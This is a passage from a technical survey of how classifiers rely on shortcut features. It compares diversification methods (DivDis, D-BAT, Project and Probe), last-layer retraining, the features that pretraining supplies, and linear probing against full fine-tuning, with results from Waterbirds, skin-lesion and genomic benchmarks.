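The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two classifiers would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the expression equals 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

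The methods also differ in what the classifiers share. DivDis trains them together as heads on one network, updating both the network and the heads. D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence, the first by ERM and each later one to disagree with those before it. Pagliardini and colleagues consider this an advantage over an earlier method that freezes a pretrained network, because a frozen network may lack a needed feature. According to Benoit and colleagues, however, both teams used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s.

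D-BAT helped most when the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label. On digits whose colour perfectly predicted the label in training, ERM scored 12.3% when tested with random colours, and the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. On images that joined digits to vehicles, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%. Accuracy reached only 58.0% when Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with other CIFAR-10 pictures, such as frogs and cats. The gain was also small on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete and accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%.

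Proponents of this view acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If a network can easily tell the unlabelled images from the training images, it can use the old feature on the training images and reverse its predictions on the unlabelled ones. That satisfies both parts of the objective without any new feature.

### Choosing a classifier with a few labels

DivDis usually trains two heads and uses 16 labelled examples to choose between them. It ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, a person labels the top ones, and the method keeps the head that predicts the most of those labels correctly. On the images that join a digit and a vehicle, one label was enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at a map of the image regions that affect each head's prediction. One pair of maps showed that one head relied on the digit and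 the other on the vehicle.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds whose training set contains only birds on matching backgrounds. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, while an ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of those two networks gave 36.0%, so labels help only if one of the candidates already relies on the bird rather than the background.

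On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with four labels did better than DFR with 128 labels or ordinary training with 128 labelled examples added. DivDis plausibly needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two trained heads, whereas DFR has to fit a new last layer.

DFR may be able to reach higher accuracy, though, since it brought Kirichenko's ResNet-50 to 89.9% after similar training without the minority groups. The two experiments differ in their details, but together they suggest that DivDis does more to reduce the number of labels needed than to raise the best achievable accuracy. DivDis also had the whole original validation set as unlabelled data, and in that set the background does not predict the type of bird.

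The advantage is less consistent when the training data contain counterexamples. On ordinary Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6% and Just Train Twice 86.7% when group labels were available for tuning. Without them, DivDis scored 81.0% and Just Train Twice 62.5%, so DivDis depended much less on group labels for tuning. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without group labels, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without.

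### Project and Probe

Choosing one of two heads uses little information, but a different classifier may work best under the new conditions. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore mixes several directions in a frozen pretrained representation.

The projection step uses the plentiful source data, meaning the original labelled training set. It looks for a direction along which a linear classifier predicts the label as well as possible, then for the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on:

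$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[\ell\left(u^\top g_B(x), y\right)\right] \quad \text{with } u \perp \Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_{i-1}$$

The $d$ directions reduce each image to $d$ numbers. The probing step then fits a linear classifier to those numbers using the target data, a small labelled set from the new conditions.

With $M$ target examples, and leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $d$, Chen and colleagues bound the extra error, up to constants, by

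$$\left\lVert (I - P_d)\, w^*_T \right\rVert_2 + \sqrt{d/M}$$

where $w^*_T$ is the best linear classifier for the new conditions on the full representation and $P_d$ projects onto the $d$ directions kept. The first term is the part of that classifier that the projection discards. The second is the error that comes from having few examples. Cutting a representation of 1,024 numbers to four makes the second term 16 times smaller. The first term stays small if the discarded directions were of little use, which is more likely under a mild shift.

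The experiments fit this. A single direction worked best on test sets where the background still matched the bird, while more directions helped on the minority groups. These results are also a reason not to eliminate shortcuts in advance. *Project with Source, Probe with Target*, the workshop version, points out that shortcut features are sometimes more predictive, so it makes sense to keep several features and use target data to set their weights.

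The comparison below is with a linear probe fitted to the same target images, which Chen and colleagues call DFR, although they do not first train the network on the task. Living17 changes which kinds of animal make up each class, and FMOW is the satellite dataset.

| Labelled target images per class | Living17, linear probe | Living17, Project and Probe | FMOW, linear probe | FMOW, Project and Probe |
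|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

On four other datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, Chen and colleagues used between 2 and 128 images per class. Project and Probe was the best method or tied for best throughout, and they reported an overall gain of 5–15% when target data was limited.

Project and Probe needs more labels than these numbers include, because Chen and colleagues used a further labelled set from the target distribution to choose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the number of directions. They describe tuning without such a set as an open problem. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information if the numbers in the representation are correlated, much as Yunis's networks could avoid earlier directions without learning new features. Chen and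 colleagues report that the method works better when the network is better pretrained, as expected under the complementary view.

### How often the shortcut holds in the unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT both depend on unlabelled data, but Benoit and colleagues show that they work best with different kinds. Let $r$ be the share of unlabelled examples that the shortcut classifier labels correctly. With two classes, a classifier that is always correct agrees with the shortcut classifier on a share $r$ of the examples.

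If the first classifier uses the shortcut, D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second classifier never agrees with the first. A second classifier that uses the core feature meets this condition when $r = 0$, as in a set of only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The DivDis penalty is lowest when the two classifiers' predictions are independent. If the two classes are equally common, independent predictions agree on half of the examples, so a second classifier that uses the core feature meets this condition when $r = 0.5$.

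The proof covers linear classifiers on points in a square. The horizontal position determines the label, the vertical position is the shortcut, and the training points come only from the two quadrants where both positions give the same label. The proof uses a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence, like D-BAT. At $r = 0$, D-BAT finds the correct boundary, while the DivDis boundary is 45 degrees away from it. At $r = 0.5$, DivDis finds the correct boundary, while D-BAT returns the shortcut with its labels reversed and gets every training point wrong. This happens because half of the unlabelled points now look like training points, and D-BAT still penalizes agreement on them.

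On joined digits and vehicles, with a small network called LeNet, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as $r$ moved away from each method's best value. Neither tuning $\alpha$ nor adding classifiers made up for the loss. But the problem was much milder on photographs. These are average accuracies on CelebA-CC:

| Unlabelled images on which the shortcut is right | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
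|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| All | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method scores best on the type of data the theory predicts, but loses less than two points on the type that suits the other method. The large drop occurs when the unlabelled images repeat the correlation in the training set, so no penalty on them can separate the two features. D-BAT also fails less completely on balanced data than the theory suggests. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, it reached 73.3% on the joined images, which were balanced.

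Calculating $r$ requires labels. The held-out images of Waterbirds are balanced, which suits DivDis, but unlabelled photographs collected in the wild would probably keep much of the correlation between bird and background, since waterbirds live near water.

### How much depends on the pretrained network

Benoit and colleagues then kept the methods fixed and tried eight pretrained networks and two untrained ones on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles, and they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The table shows six of the ten networks, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels.

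| Network, pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home, ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, labels | 33.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
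| Transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowers DivDis's accuracy by 21 points on Waterbirds-CC and 15 on Office-Home, and D-BAT's by about 11 and 17 points. On the worst group of Waterbirds-CC, only four of the sixteen combinations of method and pretrained network beat the 50% expected from random guessing. The best network is a ResNet-50 on one dataset and a transformer on the other. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was highest for the MAE transformer, doesn't predict which network will work.

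The DivDis score of 70.5% is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues turned off data augmentation, which DivDis uses by default, and used the standard copy of Waterbirds instead of Lee and colleagues' rebuilt version. They also assumed that the better DivDis head is always chosen, so the scores don't account for mistakes in choosing between heads.

The first two rows are the best evidence on whether pretraining replaces diversification. On Waterbirds-CC, pretraining alone raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 21.5 points, and DivDis alone raised it by 16.4. Together they raised it by 61.9 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains. Diversification therefore depends on pretraining here, and pretraining alone falls 40 points short of the combination. DivDis had the unlabelled images and the choice between heads, which ERM lacked, but this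 extra information was of little use to the network without pretraining.

Results on Office-Home support the opposite conclusion. D-BAT added at most 6.1 points to any network, and DivDis usually scored below ERM. Without diversification, switching from the ResNet-50 to the transformer, both pretrained with labels, added 17.6 points. No shortcut was deliberately built into this dataset, so a second classifier may have had little to correct.

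All eight networks were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, which is little pretraining by current standards. More pretraining could reduce the benefit of diversification. The larger DINOv2 models, for example, did fairly well without diverse classifiers in the completely correlated test with cats and dogs. But a model that relies on the animal in that test may not rely on the core feature in the next task.

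The choice of network also affects which unlabelled data a method needs. Benoit and colleagues showed this using CIFAR-10 pictures in two classes with two artificial shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both shortcuts matched the label in training. When the fully connected network's shortcut was always wrong on the unlabelled images and the ResNet's was right half the time, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. With the shortcuts' roles swapped, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT trains its second network to disagree with the first, so its success depends on which shortcut the first tends to learn.

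### Why more classifiers do not help

Training more classifiers did not make up for a poor choice of network when Benoit and colleagues tested each method with its second-best network, although each added classifier was another chance to find the core feature. On Waterbirds-CC, the best D-BAT classifier scored 57.1% whether they trained two, three, four or five, because the third, fourth and fifth scored only 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. DivDis varied between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its accuracy declined with many more heads, up to 64. The researchers suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to minimize, so part of this failure may come from the implementation.

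Diversity alone provably guarantees very little. Suppose the correct labels for four unlabelled images are 1111. The labellings 1010, 1100, 1001, 0101, 0011, 0110 and 0000 are diverse, since any two of them agree on at most two images, but none has more than two labels right. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data perfectly and still produce any of these labellings on the unlabelled images, so a person could have seven diverse classifiers to choose from and find none that is better than guessing.

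These strings come from a Hadamard code, a construction from coding theory in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. For $N$ images it provides $2N$ strings. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change how much they differ, so one of them can always be made to match the correct labels. The other $2N - 1$ are then diverse classifiers with at most 50% accuracy. (The code exists only for certain values of $N$, such as powers of two, a condition that the proposition omits.)

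The proof shows only that such a set of classifiers exists. Training does not pick labellings at random, and Benoit and colleagues measured how much the labellings it finds differ from random ones. They trained two new networks on a classifier's labels, starting from different random weights, and recorded how often the two agreed on unseen images. On Waterbirds, agreement was 84% for the true labels and 55% for random ones. For the classifiers found without pretraining, it was 89% with D-BAT and 91% with DivDis, so networks readily learn the rules these classifiers use, but the classifiers' worst-group accuracy was below 30%. Starting both methods from ImageNet weights left agreement almost unchanged, at 86% for each, but more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Pretraining mattered in these experiments because it changed which of the many learnable rules the methods found.

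## Whether pretrained representations contain the features a task needs

Last-layer retraining and diverse heads on a frozen network can only use features that a linear classifier can extract from the representation. Most of the evidence comes from photographs of birds, faces and everyday objects, which resemble those in ImageNet. Images of skin lesions and DNA sequences are less similar to ImageNet photographs, so pretrained representations are more likely to lack the features these tasks need. Even on Waterbirds, the representation can contain a feature that is hard to separate from the shortcut.

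### Absent, unreadable and entangled features

A feature is absent when the network gives the same representation to inputs that differ in it, so that no head can recover it.

A feature can also be present but not linearly readable, meaning that some function of the representation predicts the label but no weighted sum of its entries does. In the four-point counterexample, a linear probe could use $\varphi_2$ but not $|\varphi_2|$.

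Even a linearly readable feature can be entangled with the shortcut, so that the same numbers carry both. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, that $b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and that a network computes two numbers:

$$z_1 = a + b \qquad z_2 = a - b$$

The features $z_1 = a+b$ and $z_2 = a-b$ sum to $2a$, so a linear classifier that weights them equally identifies every bird. Deleting $z_1$ leaves $a-b$, which is zero whenever bird and background match. Deleting $z_2$ leaves $a+b$, which is zero whenever they don't. After either deletion, the classifier can't identify the bird in half of a balanced test set.

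Projecting out a whole direction is more precise than deleting a number, but it weakens the bird signal if the directions for bird and background aren't perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, removing the background direction shrinks the bird signal to 0.6 of its length, so other variation between images can obscure it more easily. The background direction also has to be estimated. If bird and background usually match in the data used for this, a classifier trained to detect the background will partly detect the bird, and removing its direction will remove some of the bird signal too. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which projecting out an estimated shortcut hurt performance on the main task.

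The usual test of whether a representation contains a feature is to fit a linear head on balanced data. A high score shows that the feature is linearly readable, but a low score may mean that the feature is absent, that it is present but not linearly readable, or that the head had too few training examples.

### Bird and background in frozen representations

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove background information from the representations of three models that had not been trained on Waterbirds: an ImageNet ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and a base-size DINOv2 transformer.

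Darbinyan and colleagues began by deleting individual numbers from the representation. They used a segmentation program to outline the bird in every training image and an attribution method to estimate how much each pixel influenced each number. They scored each number by subtracting the average influence of pixels outside the outline from the average influence of pixels inside it, then fitted a linear classifier to only the highest-scoring numbers.

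This helped with the two convolutional networks but not with DINOv2. Keeping 700 of DINOv2's numbers, nearly all of them, made no difference, and keeping only 100 lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%. The scores also varied less from number to number in DINOv2 than in the ResNet-50. Apparently most of DINOv2's numbers depend on both the bird and the background, like $z_1$ and $z_2$ above.

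Darbinyan and colleagues then looked for a linear transformation that would separate the two. They trained a linear autoencoder, which maps a representation $z$ to three vectors and reconstructs $z$ from them. One vector, $z_y$, has to predict the bird, another, $z_c$, has to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \text{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$$

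The two cross-entropy terms measure errors in predicting the bird $y$ and the background $c$, the next term measures reconstruction error, and HSIC measures statistical dependence between the two vectors. The autoencoder trains on a resampled copy of the training set in which all four groups have equal weight. On the original data, where bird and background are correlated, the HSIC term would penalize $z_y$ for containing the bird.

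The table gives worst-group accuracy for linear classifiers. For the last row, Darbinyan and colleagues fitted classifiers to part of the balanced test set and tested them on the rest.

| | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Most bird-focused numbers only | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| $z_y$ only | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| $z_y$, 20 principal components | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
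| Whole representation, balanced data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The autoencoder recovers at least 90% of the improvement that balanced data would have given for the ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and about two thirds for RegNetY. Because the encoder is linear, a linear classifier on top of it is still a linear classifier on the original representation. So a linear classifier could already have identified the bird from the original representation, and the failure was due to the bird features being entangled with others.

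The last row, which Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound, is too low for the ResNet-50. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 and a few hundred balanced images. They used an $\ell_1$ penalty, while Darbinyan and colleagues fitted their classifiers without any penalty, which risks overfitting with 2,048 numbers per image and fewer than 5,000 images. A low score from an unpenalized probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

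Better pretraining narrowed the gap between the first and last rows from 23 points for the ResNet-50 to 6 for DINOv2, which supports the view that pretraining itself reduces reliance on shortcuts. But even for DINOv2, separating the features roughly halved errors on the worst group. The autoencoder takes a lot of labeling because, like group DRO, it needs a background label for every training image.

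### Skin lesions and coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, which contain a real shortcut. Nearly half of the benign images (8,349 of 17,881) show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, while none of the 2,513 malignant ones do, so a patch perfectly predicts that the lesion is benign.

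DFR needs examples of all four groups, and the archive has no malignant lesions with patches. Le and colleagues made some by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 for the held-out set and 479 for the test set. They then trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM and fitted a new last layer on 240 balanced held-out images. Accuracy by group, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

| | ERM | DFR |
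|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. After DFR, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%, so by the usual definition the gain is 13 points instead of 21. On Waterbirds, they reproduced the larger gain that Kirichenko and colleagues reported.

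To see what the retrained model used, they drew class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to the prediction. In some images of benign lesions with patches, DFR had shifted the activity from the patch to the lesion. In others, the lesion contributed more than before, but the patch still contributed.

They then examined individual numbers in the representation. Some responded only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and DFR had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A mixed type responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A new last layer can change how much a mixed number counts, but not what it responds to. The layer could in principle cancel the patch's effect by combining several mixed numbers, as in the sum $z_1 + z_2$, but the $\ell_1$ penalty discourages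 using many numbers. On the skin images, the penalty set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving about 80 of 2,048.

The group accuracies suggest another problem, which Le and colleagues don't discuss. The retrained model is 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, though patches should lower its accuracy on malignant lesions if it still treated them as a sign of a benign one. In the held-out set, every patch on a malignant image had been pasted in, so the new last layer may have learned to treat pasting as a sign of malignancy. If so, the method of filling the missing group created a new shortcut, and the 98.6% is not evidence of robustness.

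Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. They also don't determine whether the logistic regression or the representation is at fault. The mixed results are evidence of entanglement, but the maps are not enough to determine whether the network had also failed to learn lesion features that a dermatologist would use.

### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

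A representation can also contain shortcuts absent from the new task's data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from a fact that Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used, which is that a linear model's pretrained weights survive in directions that the new training data never cover. Pretrained mistakes can therefore survive there too.

They tested this by planting a shortcut in ImageNet, adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified data and adapted it to other datasets in which the square never appeared. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image made the prediction wrong. Across a range of target datasets, networks pretrained with the shortcut were more sensitive to the square than networks pretrained on clean ImageNet. The effect was weaker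 with full fine-tuning than when they trained only the last layer, and with full fine-tuning it was weaker still for architectures other than the ResNet-18. The number of pretraining images with the square made no clear difference.

When Salman and colleagues balanced the target data by adding the square at random to images of every class, full fine-tuning removed the shortcut, but training only the last layer did not remove it completely. Entanglement is probably the cause here too. If the square shifts the representation along directions that also distinguish the classes, a linear head cannot discard the effect of the square without also discarding some of the information that separates the classes.

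The same thing happened with shortcuts made of ordinary image content. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which people tended to appear with the dogs but never with the cats. After adaptation to pictures without any people, the network was still highly sensitive to people, even with full fine-tuning. In another test, they pretrained on faces in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. After adaptation to an age-balanced set of women, the network was still more likely to classify men as old. Adding men to that set, again balanced by age, did not remove the bias when only the last layer was trained. (The main text gives the share of men as half, the appendix as a fifth.)

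These pretraining sets were small or deliberately biased, but ordinary ImageNet pretraining has similar effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a sensitivity to tennis balls, and Salman and colleagues found the same problem with chain-link fences, another ImageNet class. Overlaying a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10 pictures strongly skewed the pretrained network's predictions, but not those of a network trained from scratch.

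Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They also find that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. This fits the result that full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the yellow-square shortcut. However, someone must still know which shortcut to balance the data against, and a shortcut that comes from pretraining doesn't show up in the new task's data.

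### Features lost during training on a shortcut

Entangled features are at least present in the representation, but Yang and colleagues argue that training on a shortcut can also prevent a network from fully learning the core feature. They cite results on images that join a digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a network with a reweighted last layer scored 94% on clothing and 81% on vehicles. They report that networks trained directly on balanced data scored 97% and 90%.

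The comparison is not quite fair. The figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the higher ones appear to be what their paper calls optimal accuracy, the score of a network trained and tested on images with the digit blacked out. That network trained all its layers without the shortcut. The other network had shortcut-free data only for its last layer, taken from a reserved fifth of the training set, and its test images included digits that contradicted the label. Some of the gap may therefore come from the smaller amount of shortcut-free data or from interference by the digits. Kirichenko and colleagues say these results almost match the optimum, which is a reasonable description of the clothing results but a generous one for vehicles.

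Their test with coloured digits is a better comparison, because the reference network, which scored 94.5%, trained on the same kind of image with colours assigned at random. The table adds the results for incomplete correlations between colour and label:

| Correlation in training | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst group | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DFR, worst group | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

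The held-out data for the new last layer had random colours in every case, so a shortage of such data can't by itself explain why DFR does worse as the correlation rises. The network must have learned the digits less well, as Qiu and colleagues' analysis of the weakened learning signal predicts. Yang and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect, though the drop is less than three points at correlations up to 95%.

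However, neither of these networks was pretrained. Yang and colleagues treat the first stage of training as pretraining, but it was a single narrow task with a built-in shortcut. A shortcut does less harm to a network that starts with the core feature. Kirichenko's pretrained ResNet-50 reached 89.9% on Waterbirds after training without the mismatched images and then getting a new last layer. Including those images in training before the last layer was replaced raised this only to 90.2%. Complete correlation therefore did almost no damage to a bird feature that pretraining had already supplied.

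Recent theory is less favourable to networks trained from scratch. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained on a task where the true label is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and proves that a spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. The paper notes that DFR's assumption that the network learns both features still lacks a theoretical justification. But in Qiu and colleagues' setting, the network eventually learned the core feature as long as the spurious correlation was incomplete, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and the training procedure.

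*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer. Shallow layers contribute to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the core feature. A feature missing from the final representation may therefore survive in an earlier layer, where last-layer retraining can't reach it. How much each layer contributes varies with the dataset and the architecture, so no single layer is always the right one to retrain.

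### Small networks and genomic foundation models

Yang and colleagues' other evidence comes from *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which compares models pretrained on DNA with small convolutional networks trained only on the task at hand. The benchmark has eighteen tasks, such as finding regulatory elements and predicting chemical modifications of histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. For each task, an automated procedure called DASHA searched for suitable filter sizes and spacings and tuned the training settings. The pretrained models' scores come from an earlier publication.

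| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data (base pairs) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9M | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 500M | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 2.5B | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human genomes | 500M | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 |
| Wide ResNet | 2.0M | none | 0.694 |
| DASHA | up to 10.5M | none | 0.761 |

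DASHA has the highest average score, ahead of all ten pretrained models in the comparison. The histone tasks account for much of its lead. In the two other fields that Xu and colleagues examined, supervised models came within a point of the best foundation model on satellite images and beat most foundation models at forecasting time series.

Yang and colleagues conclude that genomic foundation models have learned some of the critical features but not all of them. The result is consistent with this, but it doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the architecture. DASHA chose an architecture for each of the eighteen tasks, while each foundation model used the same one for all of them. Without the search, a plain Wide ResNet scored 0.694, and four of the ten pretrained models beat it. Much of DASHA's advantage therefore comes from fitting the architecture to the task. Most of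 the foundation models learned by predicting DNA sequence rather than by training on a mixture of labelled tasks that included the benchmark's own, so those models don't meet the conditions of Yang and colleagues' argument.

The table suggests that the breadth of the pretraining data matters more than its volume. The 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.075 higher when pretrained on many species than when pretrained on human genomes, although the human data contained over a hundred times as many base pairs. Making the many-species model five times larger didn't help. At least in this field, scale alone has not been enough to provide the features the tasks need.

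The benefit of pretraining also depends on how many labelled examples the task provides. When Xu and colleagues cut the task data to 20%, two of the three genomic foundation models they tested overtook the supervised networks, and the one that had done worst with all the data did best. The pretrained models evidently had useful features, but with enough labelled data a small network could learn equally good or better ones.

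## Linear probing compared with full fine-tuning

The method of adaptation partly determines whether the classifier relies on the core feature, even when the pretrained representation contains it. The best-known argument for linear probing is that full fine-tuning damages good features, but most of the evidence for this comes from tests without a deliberate shortcut.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which $B$ holds the pretrained features and $v$ is a new last layer with random or zero weights. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their targets, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the features is

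$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The sign is reversed in the paper, but this doesn't affect the argument. As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of a single-layer model, the updates change the response only to directions that vary in the training data. But here the last layer also changes, and it ends up matching the features that changed but not those that did not. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

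Suppose, for example, that the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the network computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, which it multiplies by a number $v$. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the correct value of $v$ is 1. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero.

Linear probing keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ and learns $v = 1$, which is right for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are very small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its initial value of 1. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. Since $x_2$ was always zero in training, $b_2$ is still 1, and the network computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$. It fits the training data perfectly, but its prediction is 21% too low on an input where only $x_2$ is present. If $v$ starts at 2, it ends at about 1.82, and the prediction for the same input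 is 82% too high. Early stopping wouldn't fix either case, because $v$ never reaches 1 during training.

If $v$ starts at 1, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) builds on this idea by fitting the last layer first and then updating the whole network.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can correct them. The paper's proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone is enough, so the case for LP-FT rests on experiments.

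### Results on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets, using a CLIP transformer for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for the rest. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT improved on full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. It was the best method, or within the margin of error of the best, on all ten shifted sets.

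Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets, but most of the average gap comes from three, where it led by 18 to 24 points: DomainNet (training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs). Fine-tuning won on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble the original datasets. It also won on Living17, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network. Linear probing apparently needs both good features and a large shift to beat fine-tuning, as the theory predicts.

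The direct evidence for distortion is less clear. On Living17, fine-tuning moved the representations of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The in-distribution representations moved farther, as predicted, but the shifted ones still moved 89% as far, whereas in the theory features outside the training directions don't move at all. LP-FT moved both about one-twentieth as far, so it may help mostly by keeping the network close to its pretrained state.

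More importantly for shortcuts, most of these tests don't involve spurious correlations. DomainNet changes the style of the picture, Living17 changes the kinds of animal in each class, and FMOW changes the continent shown in the satellite images. On Waterbirds, both bird and background vary in the training set, so fine-tuning can change the features for both, and the theory doesn't predict which one the classifier will use. LP-FT made no difference in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test with tinted images.

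### Simplicity bias after adaptation

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested the three methods on data with a shortcut. They paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with an MNIST digit, so a bird, for example, usually appeared with a 2. The picture determined the label. They adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then tested it on STL pictures paired with random digits. A classifier that used only the digit would score about 10% on this test.

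| Training images with the matching digit | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

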